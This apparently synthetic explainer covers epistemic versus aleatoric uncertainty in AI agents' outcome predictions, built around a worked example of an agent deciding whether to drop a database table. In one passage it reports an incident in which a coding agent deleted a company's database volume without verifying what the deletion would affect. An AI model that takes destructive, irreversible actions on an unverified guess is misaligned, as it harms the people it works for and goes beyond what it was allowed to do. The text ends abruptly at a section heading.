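# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in predictions of what an agent's action will do

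## What are the two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction about an action?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as running a command, editing a file, or moving a robot arm. Many agents predict what an action will do before they take it, and they are rarely certain. Statisticians and engineers sort the uncertainty in such a prediction into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty ("ignorance" for short) comes from missing knowledge, and obtaining that knowledge would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty ("chance" for short) comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain however much the predictor learned.

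In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. They can resolve their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary (it means head), but even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities.

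### Agents, world models and outcome predictions

An agent's policy picks its actions, and its world model predicts their results. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team describes a policy as mapping states to actions, and a world model as mapping a state and an action to the next state. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

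A world model can be a separate program or an ability of the same network that picks the actions, and the Qwen Team tried both. Its models cover seven kinds of computer environment, including terminals, web pages and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the world model writes out the error message that would appear if the machine ran out of memory. In another, the agent taps "Buy Now" and the world model generates the checkout screen.

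What a world model estimates can be written as

p(outcome | situation, action)

which reads: the probability of each possible outcome, given the agent's present situation and the action it is considering. These probabilities are the outcome prediction, and over all the possible outcomes they add up to 1.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) separates two things that "situation" could mean: the true state of the environment, and the context, which is the text that describes this state to a language model. The true state of a company's servers may be far too large for one prompt, so the context can leave out facts that affect the result. The paper also splits the real process into two steps. The action moves the environment into a new state, and the new state produces whatever the agent observes next. A prediction can therefore be uncertain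 because the context omits something that is true right now, or because the steps that follow are random even for somebody who knows the present state completely.

A language world model produces text, but we can easily estimate probabilities from it by sampling a hundred continuations and counting how many contain a failure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a more direct method for machine-learning programs, in which the world model predicts the probabilities that a run will finish cleanly or end in various types of error. A search procedure uses the probability of a clean finish to help rank the candidate programs. It then uses the largest probability in the prediction to decide whether to run the chosen program or rely on the prediction instead.

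### One prediction, two situations

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's database and finds an old table. It considers dropping the table, which means deleting it and everything in it. Its outcome prediction gives a 10% chance of harm and a 90% chance of no harm.

In the ignorance version of this example, dropping the table is certain to break another service if one still reads it, and harmless otherwise. Whether one does is already settled, but the agent does not know the answer. It has seen many tables of this age and type, and about one in ten was still being read by another service.

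In the chance version, the agent knows that nothing reads the table, but the database connection fails mid-operation one time in ten and leaves damaged data behind. The agent can't predict when this will happen from anything it can inspect, including logs, server load and time of day.

To get the probability of harm, take each state of affairs that the agent considers possible, multiply its probability by the probability of harm in that state, and add up the results:

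- Ignorance version: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
- Chance version: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The two predictions are numerically identical, so any quantity computed from them alone is the same too. For example, *MLE-World* uses a rule based on the largest probability, which is 90% in both versions.

In the ignorance version, the agent can search the other services' code for the table's name before dropping the table, and the 10% will move close to 0% or close to 100%. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm and the delay would be. In the chance version, the figure stays at 10% whatever the agent reads. If somebody restored the whole system and the agent dropped the same table again and again, the ignorance version would produce harm every time or never, while the chance version would produce it about one time in ten.

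Uncertainty about a single event can change from chance to ignorance while the event's probability stays the same. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in a 1997 review by a panel of the US National Research Council, describes a bet on a coin flip. Before the flip, all the uncertainty is due to chance. After the coin has landed, but before anyone has looked, there is just as much uncertainty, all of it due to ignorance.

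A real accident closely resembles the ignorance version. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into an obstacle and deleted a storage volume to get past it. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of its internal process, and there is no sign that the agent ever estimated the probability of harm. But the agent could have looked up what the deletion would affect, because that was already a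 fact about the system.

### Where the two words come from

*It's all in your head* (2026) traces "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatory" or "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game. Philosophers used these terms for two meanings of the word "probability" before anyone used them for two kinds of uncertainty. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking dated the modern concept of probability to the decade around 1660 and held that the word covered both degree of belief and statistical frequency from the start.

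*The History of Emergences* (Daston, 2007), an essay on Hacking's book, shows how readily people still confuse the two. "A 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" may mean that the meteorologists are 70% certain of rain, or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past. The official interpretation is closest to the second, but meteorologists and laypeople have defended both readings. Historians have disputed Hacking's date. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found similar ideas about evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination. But Daston observes that even the critics largely kept Hacking's framing of the problem.

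Risk analysts later used the words to label the uncertainty in a model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1996 paper by Hora for this use. Earthquake engineers adopted it at about the same time. Two large studies had estimated significantly different earthquake hazards for most of the sites they examined in the eastern United States, where nuclear plants were operating, and nobody could fully explain why. In 1993 the Department of Energy, the US nuclear regulator and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute therefore set up a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to recommend a better method.

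In its 1997 *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), SSHAC used "epistemic" for uncertainty that further research and better earthquake data could in principle reduce, and "aleatory" for uncertainty that, for all practical purposes, nobody can reduce. The committee preferred these words because the alternatives were ambiguous. Other writers, for example, had called ignorance simply "uncertainty". The committee also imagined analysts who had thousands of years of earthquake records for a site. Their ignorance would shrink to almost nothing, but they still could not forecast the strongest shaking at the site in the coming year.

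One of SSHAC's worked examples has both kinds of uncertainty in a single prediction. An event happens at random, and the analysts are unsure how often. They put a probability of 0.4 on a rate of once in 100 years and 0.6 on once in 1,000 years. The probability of at least one event in 50 years is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower one, and the weighted average is 19%. The 39% and 5% describe chance, while the weights describe the analysts' ignorance of the rate. Somebody who hears only "19%" learns neither. The committee warned that when ignorance is very large, the average alone is an incomplete report for decision-makers.

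Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s and narrowed their meaning. According to Gruber and colleagues, the missing knowledge behind epistemic uncertainty could at first be of almost any sort, such as expert knowledge, further variables or the right form of model. Researchers using deep neural networks came to assume that the network was flexible enough to represent the truth, so only the right parameters were missing and more training data would supply them. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares the usage of physicists and machine-learning researchers, likewise reports that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about parameters after training.

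The older, wider sense fits an agent better. More training could teach the database agent how often old tables have readers, but not whether this table has one, which it would learn by checking the system.

### Model class, posterior, ensemble and entropy

A learning method picks its predictor from a set of candidates called the model class. For a coin, a small model class might hold eleven candidates, with heads probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the coin's true probability is 0.25, no candidate is exactly right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this mismatch as ignorance and call it model uncertainty. The learner may also fail to find the best candidate in the class because it has seen too few tosses. They count this as ignorance too and call it approximation uncertainty. The uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor is chance.

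The posterior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the candidates after seeing the data. In the ignorance version of the table example, two candidates matter: "a service reads the table", which makes harm certain, and "no service reads it", which rules harm out. The posterior gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Now suppose the agent opens last month's query log and finds no reads, and suppose that a table with a reader would show such an empty month one time in five. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of a reader:

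(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

The risk has fallen from 10% to about 2%. In the chance version, the posterior puts all the probability on one candidate, "the connection fails one time in ten", so the risk is still 10% after the empty log.

When the candidates output probabilities, a posterior over them amounts to a probability distribution over possible probabilities, called a second-order distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Kull and Flach about forecasting rain. On one day, a forecaster puts the chance at 50% and is sure of that figure. On another, the forecaster's best guess is 20%, but the forecaster has little data and would not be surprised if the figure were far off. The second-order distribution is narrow around 50% on the first day and wide around 20% on the second.

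Nobody can compute an exact posterior for a network with billions of parameters. A common substitute is an ensemble, several models trained for the same task, whose disagreement stands in for the spread of the posterior. Take ten models that mirrored the posterior perfectly. In the ignorance version one of them would output a 100% probability of harm and the other nine 0%. In the chance version all ten would output 10%. The average is 10% both times. (Real ensembles need not split so neatly.)

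Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome 0 bits. A 10/90 split has

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

and so the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits in both versions. The individual models differ, with 0 bits each in the ignorance version and 0.47 each in the chance version, and the standard formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty starts from that contrast.

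### Why a calibrated 10% does not reveal its kind

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated agent gives a 10% probability of harm for each of 1,000 actions, about 100 of them should do harm.

If the agent drops 1,000 tables in the ignorance version, about 100 of them have a reader, so about 100 deletions do harm. If it drops 1,000 tables in the chance version, the connection fails about 100 times, so about 100 deletions do harm there too. An auditor who has only the predictions and the results sees the same record in both cases, with 1,000 predictions of 10% and about 100 harms. The agent is calibrated in both cases, because calibration compares the predicted probability with the average rate of harm over many cases. That average is the same whether every table carried a one-in-ten risk or about 100 deletions were certain to do harm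 and the rest were certain to be safe.

*It's all in your head* gives a more general reason, drawing on the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, whatever the source of the uncertainty. If someone knows only the chance of an event and regards repeated trials as interchangeable, their degree of belief that it will happen next time must equal that chance. A known one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten degree of belief that comes from ignorance are therefore expressed by the same number.

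An agent can be well calibrated without having learned all it could. Suppose a second agent searches the code before each of the 1,000 deletions in the ignorance version, and always finds any code that reads the table. It predicts a 100% chance of harm for about 100 tables and 0% for the rest. This agent is calibrated too, and its predictions identify which tables it should not delete. No agent could make such predictions in the chance version, because nothing it can inspect beforehand distinguishes the hundred operations that will fail.

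## When does the difference change what an agent should do?

We can score the outcomes to see whether the two versions of the database example call for different actions. Suppose removing an unused table is worth 10 points to the company, causing harm is worth −100, and leaving the table alone is worth 0. The agent can also first search the other services' code for the table's name, which subtracts 1 point. For now, assume the search finds every service that reads the table.

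An agent can compare its options by their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value is what economists call an expected-utility agent, "utility" being their word for how much a result is worth.

Dropping the table straight away has the same expected value in both versions:

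0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

Abstaining yields 0, so an agent with only these two options should leave the table alone in both versions.

The search separates them. In the ignorance version, it comes back empty nine times in ten, and the agent drops the table and gains 10. One time in ten it finds a reader, and the agent leaves the table alone. With the cost of the search, that makes

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

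In the chance version, the search leaves the risk at 10%, so abstaining is still the best choice and the agent has lost 1 point by searching. It should therefore search in the ignorance version and abstain in the chance version.

If harm subtracts 50 instead of 100, dropping the table at once yields 9 − 5 = 4 in both versions. Checking first still yields 8 in the ignorance version but only 3 in the chance version, because the search subtracts 1 and the agent then drops the table anyway.

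| Option | Ignorance, harm costs 100 | Chance, harm costs 100 | Ignorance, harm costs 50 | Chance, harm costs 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop at once | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | **8** | −1 | **8** | 3 |

The right choice also depends on how large the harm would be. In the chance version, the agent should abstain if the harm is a loss of 100 but act at once if it is a loss of 50. In the ignorance version, if the harm is a loss of only 5, the agent should drop the table without checking, because that yields 8.5 and checking first yields 8.

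A rule based only on the size of the risk cannot give the right answer in every case. "Check whenever the risk exceeds 5%" works well in the ignorance version but wastes a point every time in the chance version. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built from large language models, describes the same problem more generally. Many systems predict the risk of failure and step in when it passes a threshold. The survey reports a proposal to estimate "intervention advantage" instead, meaning how much better off the agent would be if it stepped in now than if it carried on. Thresholds on risk are optimal only if this advantage rises steadily with the risk. With harm at 100, the risk is 10% in both versions, but checking beats the best alternative by 8 points in the ignorance version and loses to it by 1 point in the chance version.

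### Checks that miss things

Real searches are imperfect. A program might assemble the table's name from pieces while it runs, or a service's code might sit somewhere the agent cannot read. Suppose the search finds only 80% of live dependencies, meaning services that still read the table, and harm costs 100 again. Out of 1,000 tables, 100 have a reader. The search finds 80 of these and misses 20. The agent leaves the 80 alone and drops the other 920, so the value per table is

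(900 × 10 − 20 × 100) / 1,000 − 1 = 6

That is 2 points worse than a perfect search but far better than abstaining. After an empty search, the risk is about 2.2%, the same as after the empty query log. With these stakes, dropping a table has a higher expected value than abstaining whenever the risk is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

The original 10% risk is only just above that threshold, but if a search finds only 5% of live dependencies, an empty result lowers the risk to about 9.5%, which is still too high. The agent should then abstain whatever the search finds, so the search has no value to it. A search has to find at least 20% of live dependencies to be worth running.

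An agent can also be wrong about how good its search is. Suppose it believes the search finds 80% of live dependencies when it really finds 5%. It drops 995 of the 1,000 tables and does harm 95 times, for an average of −1.5 points per table, which is worse than dropping every table without searching. An agent that checks therefore needs a reasonable estimate of what its checks would miss.

### Backups

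Some precautions leave the uncertainty alone and lower the stakes. Suppose a backup costs 1 point and reduces the cost of harm from 100 to 20, the cost of an outage while somebody restores the data. Backing up and then dropping the table yields

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 6

in both versions. The risk of harm is still 10%, and its kind has not changed. But in the chance version the best option is now to back up and go ahead, where before it was to abstain. In the ignorance version a perfect search is still better, at 8. If the search finds only 80% of live dependencies, it ties with the backup at 6, and the agent does better by using both. If it searches first and makes a backup only when the search comes back empty, it gets about 6.7.

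The backup also makes the search less valuable. Once a backup exists, dropping the table is worth 7, and a perfect search would raise that to 9, a gain of only 2. Without the backup, the same search would raise the agent's expected value from 0 to 9.

Backups are practical partly because an agent can use them without knowing which kind of uncertainty it faces. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about restricting what an agent may do, for example by denying it permission for irreversible operations. Such limits protect against harm even when the agent's confidence estimates are bad.

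### The value of information

The theory behind these calculations is much older than AI agents. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision-maker who can either act or gather more information at each stage, and who incurs losses for acting wrongly and for sampling. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the arithmetic for business decisions and defined the quantities people still use.

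The expected value of perfect information is how much more a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning the true state of the world before choosing than by choosing now. In the ignorance version with harm at 100, this is 9 − 0 = 9, because an agent that chooses now abstains and so passes up 10 points nine times in ten. With harm at 50, it is 9 − 4 = 5, because the agent acts and so loses 50 points one time in ten.

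Perfect information is rarely available, but its value is easy to compute, and Raiffa and Schlaifer show that sampling is never worth more than that. In the ignorance version with harm at 100, the limit is 9 points, so an agent can reject any check that uses up more than 9 points without working out how good the check is.

For a real check, the corresponding quantity is the expected value of sample information:

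average over results of (value of the best action given the result) − value of the best action now

For the search that finds 80% of live dependencies, this is 7 − 0 = 7. Subtracting the 1 point deducted for searching leaves 6, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. Before any such deduction, an expected-utility agent never expects to lose from a check whose reliability it judges correctly, because it could ignore the result. The agent gains nothing from a check if no result would change its choice, as with the 5% search.

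The method assumes that the loss from checking and the value of the final result can be measured in the same unit and added. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that this holds more often than one might think. Their example is a clinic director who is deciding whether to adopt a new drug and can use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a good decision and the loss from further trials.

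The two versions differ in the value of the checks the agent can actually make. Perfect information would also be worth 9 points in the chance version, but there it would mean knowing in advance whether the connection will fail on this attempt, and the agent can't learn that from any search, log or colleague.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.47 bits in both versions, whether the penalty for harm is 5 points or 5,000. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) allows other measures of uncertainty, and defines the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty from performing it. DeGroot suggested basing the measure on the available actions and their losses when these are known.

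Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build on this idea. They argue that machine-learning researchers have attached too many different quantities to the two words, and they propose to start from the decision instead. In their account, the uncertainty in a prediction is the loss that the agent expects if it takes the action that looks best to it:

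uncertainty = minimum over actions of the expected loss

Loss here is the shortfall from the best possible choice. Dropping a table when harm follows loses 100, keeping a table that could safely have been dropped loses 10, and the right choice loses 0. At a 10% risk of harm, the expected loss is 10 for dropping the table and 9 for abstaining. The uncertainty is the smaller of these, 9. If harm loses only 50, the expected losses are 5 and 9, so the same 10% prediction gives an uncertainty of 5.

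Entropy is a special case, the right measure when the action is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Variance is the right measure when the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error. Neither case describes an agent deciding whether to drop a database table.

Bickford Smith and colleagues call the average drop in uncertainty from new data the expected uncertainty reduction. In the example of the 80% search with harm at 100, the search finds a reader 8% of the time. The agent then knows what to do, so the uncertainty is 0. The other 92% of the time, the search finds no reader and the uncertainty is about 2.2. The average is 2, so the search reduces the uncertainty by 9 − 2 = 7 on average. This equals the value of sample information from the previous calculation. Bickford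 Smith and colleagues show that the two are equal whenever the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' theorem.

Uncertainty drops only on average, and a particular result can increase it. If the harm is 50 and the agent finds a vague comment in the code that raises its estimate of the risk from 10% to 15%, its uncertainty rises from 5 to 7.5.

On this account, nobody can say how much of the uncertainty is reducible without specifying three things:

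- **The loss.** If harm costs nothing, dropping the table is always right, and there is no uncertainty for a search to reduce.
- **The learning method**, meaning whatever turns data into new predictions. For a language model this could be reading text in its prompt. If the model overlooks the one relevant line in a long search result, the search has reduced nothing.
- **The way of gathering data.** An agent that reads only server-load statistics will never find out whether a service reads the table, however long it goes on.

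One can split the total uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part by imagining an unlimited supply of data. But the paper advises against giving this split much weight in practice, where data are always limited, and recommends estimating how much a finite amount of data would reduce the uncertainty. For an agent, those data usually come from the next check or two.

Even that estimate can go wrong, because the agent has to use its own model to predict what a check will find. The agent that overrated its search made exactly this mistake. (Mutual information, the usual stand-in for ignorance, can also be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction.)

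An agent may seldom know exactly how bad each outcome would be, and Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to know what the loss should be. Rough estimates are often enough, though. In the ignorance version with a perfect search, checking is the best option whenever the harm counts for more than 10 points, so the agent only has to judge whether breaking a service is worse than keeping a useless table.

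Longer sequences of checks are harder to plan. The classical tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that cannot see the true state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and can choose actions purely to learn more. According to Lin and colleagues, the classical methods generally assume that the agent knows how its actions change the environment and how its observations depend on the state. Agents built on language models generally have no explicit model of either, so they can only approximate the calculation.

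### When the distinction makes no difference

Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, has to choose once, cannot check or ask anybody, and will learn nothing in time to use it. The kind of uncertainty is then irrelevant to its choice. The expected value of dropping the table depends only on the average probability of harm, which is 10% in both versions. Any mixture of ignorance and chance that averages to 10% gives an expected value of −1 if the harm is 100 and 4 if the harm is 50.

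The distinction can also make no difference to what the agent should do when checks are available. If harm is a loss of 5, the agent should drop the table at once in both versions. If harm is a loss of 100 and the only available check is a loss of 20, it should abstain in both. In such cases the agent doesn't need to work out which kind of uncertainty it has.

### Repeated choices

An agent that will face the same choice many times can learn from the results of its own actions. In a slightly different form of the chance version, the agent thinks the connection is equally likely to be sound and never fail or to be faulty and fail one time in five. The risk on the first deletion is still 10%, and with harm at 100, that deletion on its own is still worth −1.

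But suppose there are 1,000 unused tables to remove, and the agent plans to stop after the first failure. If the connection is sound, it gains 10,000 points. If the connection is faulty, it can expect about four successes before the first failure, for a total of 40 − 100 = −60 points. The average of the two is 4,970 points. With a known failure rate of one in ten, no such plan works, because the agent learns nothing about the next attempt from a failure, so it should leave all 1,000 tables alone.

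The agent in this example accepts a small expected loss on the first table because the result is informative. (It would be a poor plan if the first failure could destroy the company. The figures assume that harm costs 100 points and no more.)

Repetition also matters if the agent learns nothing along the way. Suppose someone orders all 1,000 deletions at once. With a known failure rate of 10%, the number of harms will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. If the uncertainty is instead about whether the connection is sound or faulty, there will be either no harms or about 200. The expected number is 100 either way, but a company that could survive 150 harms and not 200 should care a great deal about the difference.

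### Asking somebody who knows more

Ignorance is always somebody's ignorance. The agent may not know whether a service reads the table, while the database administrator does.

Lin and colleagues contrast two rules for handing over a decision. Under a rule from Chow (1970), a classifier declines to answer when the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold that depends only on the penalty for declining. Under the rule from later work on "learning to defer", a system should defer to an expert when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking.

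With harm at 100, the agent's expected loss is 9 in both versions. Suppose asking the administrator adds 3 points to the loss. In the ignorance version, the administrator knows the answer, so deferring has a total expected loss of 3, and the agent should ask. In the chance version, the administrator can't predict the connection either, so deferring has a total expected loss of 12. Chow's rule doesn't distinguish the two cases because their probabilities are the same.

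Where an agent should look for information depends on what it is missing. Lin and colleagues recommend asking a clarifying question when the user's request is ambiguous, and looking the answer up or deferring when the agent lacks a fact. They classify an ambiguous request as aleatoric, but it fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty better because a single question to the user could settle it. Their advice holds under either label. For example, an agent should ask the user which of two tables they meant, because searching the code won't reveal that, but it should search the code to find which services read the tables, because the user may not know.

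### Irreversible steps

An irreversible action ends the agent's chance to use anything it learns later. Instead of dropping the table, the agent could rename it and wait a week. Any service that reads the table would fail to find it, somebody would notice, and the agent could change the name back. If that brief disruption costs 5 points, the plan yields

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

in the ignorance version, slightly more than the code search. In the chance version a quiet week is no help, because the connection is as likely as before to fail during the eventual deletion.

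The timing of a check or a request for help therefore matters as much as its quality. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can recover the most value by deferring before it commits itself. Two agents may face the same risk of failure even when a simple question could still help only one of them. Lin and colleagues treat the choice of when to defer as a stopping problem, because waiting may bring evidence about whether the agent needs help but also risks an irreversible mistake.

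### Should an agent be more cautious about unknown odds?

Everything so far assumes an agent that averages over its ignorance, but many people do not choose that way. The standard theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which reasonable people decline to follow this theory even after thinking it over.

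In one of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and a second urn holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people are indifferent between the colours within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the second urn than on red from the first, and likewise for black. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black from the first urn would each need a probability below 50%, and the two would then add up to less than 100%.

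Another example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both. These preferences therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that a payoff common to two options should not affect the choice between them.

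Ellsberg called what people seemed to be avoiding "ambiguity". It depends on how much information someone has, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. He admitted that he had collected most of the responses informally, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by Chipman with similar results. He was impressed by who persisted, including Savage, who wanted to keep choices that broke his own principle when Ellsberg last tested him.

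Later theorists turned this kind of caution into formal rules. *Ellsberg 1961*, a study of Ellsberg's paper and its influence, cites a well-known one, the "maxmin expected utility" of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989). The agent keeps a set of probabilities it considers reasonable. It scores each action by its lowest expected value under any of them, and picks the action with the highest score.

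In the database example with harm at 50, dropping the table is worth 4 if the agent knows that the risk is 10%, so it goes ahead. If it knows only that the risk is between 5% and 20%, dropping the table is worth 7 at 5% and −2 at 20%. Its score is therefore −2, and the agent abstains. Under this rule, ignorance about the risk changes the choice even when the agent can't learn more.

The case for such caution is that a single probability doesn't show how little evidence may support it. An agent may estimate "10%" from thousands of similar tables or from almost nothing, and it seems reckless to treat the two estimates alike if the harm would be severe. Ellsberg thought that someone who has settled on a best estimate can still ask how reliable it is, and may reasonably let the answer affect what they do.

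One reply from defenders of expected utility is the sure-thing principle. Suppose you would choose red over black if you knew the ball was not yellow, and would not care which you chose if you knew it was yellow. It is hard to see why you should choose differently just because you don't know whether it is yellow.

Another reply uses a strategy that Ellsberg mentions in connection with experiments by Howard Raiffa. A bettor who may choose the colour flips a coin to decide which one to bet on in the unknown urn. The chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn is no worse than the known one. The strategy has limited use for the database agent, which has no action equivalent to betting that harm will occur.

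A further defence attributes the choices to human psychology. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky argue that people avoid the unknown urn largely because they are comparing it with a known one. Arló-Costa and Helzner (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion*, describe this explanation as an indirect defence of Savage. If it is right, the preference is weak evidence about how a well-designed agent should choose.

Expected-utility calculations already account for much of the apparent need for special caution about unknown odds. An agent that uses them will check before acting when the check is worthwhile, and it will avoid 1,000 deletions that might all go through the same faulty connection if the company could not survive the worst case.

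The remaining case is an agent that must choose once, without checking, on a poorly supported estimate. Here the maxmin rule has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the range, and that takes as much judgement as choosing a single probability. Only the top of the range affects the decision. With harm at 50, the agent drops the table if the top is 15% and abstains if it is 20%. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the agent never drops a table.

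A maxmin agent and an expected-utility agent often choose the same action when a good check is available. If the search is perfect, searching first is worth at least 7 points at any probability from 5% to 20%, so both agents would search before touching the table.

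## Is the boundary between ignorance and chance real or chosen?

In the chance version of the database example, the connection fails one time in ten and the agent cannot predict when. The failures may be random, or they may have a cause the agent cannot observe. Some writers on uncertainty hold that some outcomes are random regardless of what anyone knows. Others think "irreducible" is meaningful only relative to a predictor's inputs and model class. A more pragmatic group uses "epistemic" for the uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce and "aleatoric" for the rest.

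### Is anything random whatever anyone knows?

Quantum physics is the best candidate for chance that doesn't come from ignorance. On the Copenhagen interpretation, nothing in the present state of the world determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so even complete knowledge of that state would give only probabilities.

Coins and dice are weaker candidates. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, appeals to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate what happens next. The demon could predict every coin toss, and also the turbulence and sensor noise that textbooks call aleatoric, because classical physics is deterministic. Even quantum randomness depends on the interpretation. In the many-worlds interpretation every outcome happens and observers don't know which branch they are in, while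 in Bohmian mechanics the particles have definite positions that nobody knows. The post concludes that calling an uncertainty aleatoric is a choice of level of description, in which the modeller decides to treat everything below some scale as noise. (A language model wrote the text from the author's ideas, and the forum's moderators delisted it for that reason.)

Commenters reasonably objected that chaotic systems amplify tiny differences, so quantum randomness can grow until it affects visible events, possibly including a coin toss. One estimated that the demon's predictions for a gas would fail after 30 or 40 collisions per molecule if it misjudged gravity by the effect of moving one electron's mass a Planck length (far less than the width of a proton) at the edge of the visible universe. At the commenter's figure of 6 billion collisions a second, that takes less than ten billionths of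 a second. Another pointed out that many-worlds doesn't help a predictor inside the physical world, because no prediction made beforehand can match the results in every branch.

These objections make the demon a poor guide to what any real agent could learn. They don't show that a given database failure is random, but an agent rarely needs to know whether it is. If a failure depends on molecular motions that nobody can measure, the agent should plan for it the same way whether or not those motions were predetermined. Even the post describes the distinction as useful in practice. An engineer would waste a lot of effort trying to learn to predict the thermal noise in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

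Many engineers keep the physical distinction but qualify it. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact, as in the wind load on a building. They treat the wind as random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so any model of that randomness also has epistemic uncertainty, which more records reduce.

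### A straight line through a curve

The choice of model class can create apparent randomness where there is none. Suppose that copying a table takes exactly 3 minutes plus the square of its size in gigabytes. Tables of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gigabytes then take 4, 7, 12, 19 and 28 minutes, every time. An agent tries to learn this from past copies, but its model class contains only straight lines. If the five sizes are equally common, the line with the smallest average squared error is

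minutes = 6 × size − 4

which predicts 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 minutes. Each prediction is wrong by 1 or 2 minutes. A million more copies would leave the line where it is and the errors as large as before. If the agent assumes that copying times scatter randomly around its line, it will estimate a standard deviation of about 1.7 minutes and treat it as noise. Once the model class includes curves with a squared term, the error disappears.

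Statisticians call this leftover error model bias. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe two schools that classify it in opposite ways. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains for the best model in the chosen class. The 1.7 minutes are then aleatoric, since no amount of data will shrink them. Some members of this school take it as an axiom that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the data grow without limit, which model bias doesn't do. The other school defines aleatoric uncertainty as only what no model could predict from the given inputs. Here that is nothing, so the 1.7 minutes are epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count the mismatch as ignorance.

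If epistemic uncertainty is what knowledge could reduce, Hüllermeier and Waegeman are right, because someone who learned the curve's shape would predict every copying time exactly. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the other convention also carries a practical risk, because people who label an error aleatoric may never try a better model. Still, an agent that cannot change its model class during a task cannot remove the 1.7-minute error, and has to allow for it when planning.

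A narrow model class can also hide ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a learner that must separate two kinds of points by drawing a rectangle around one kind. If the learner may use only upright rectangles, all the rectangles that fit its data agree about two of three new points. If it may also tilt them, the fitting rectangles disagree about all three. The data are the same in both cases, so the learner is more certain with upright rectangles only because it assumed more.

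Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect large neural networks to have very little model bias, but no network, however flexible, can use a fact that is missing from its input.

### Inputs nobody recorded

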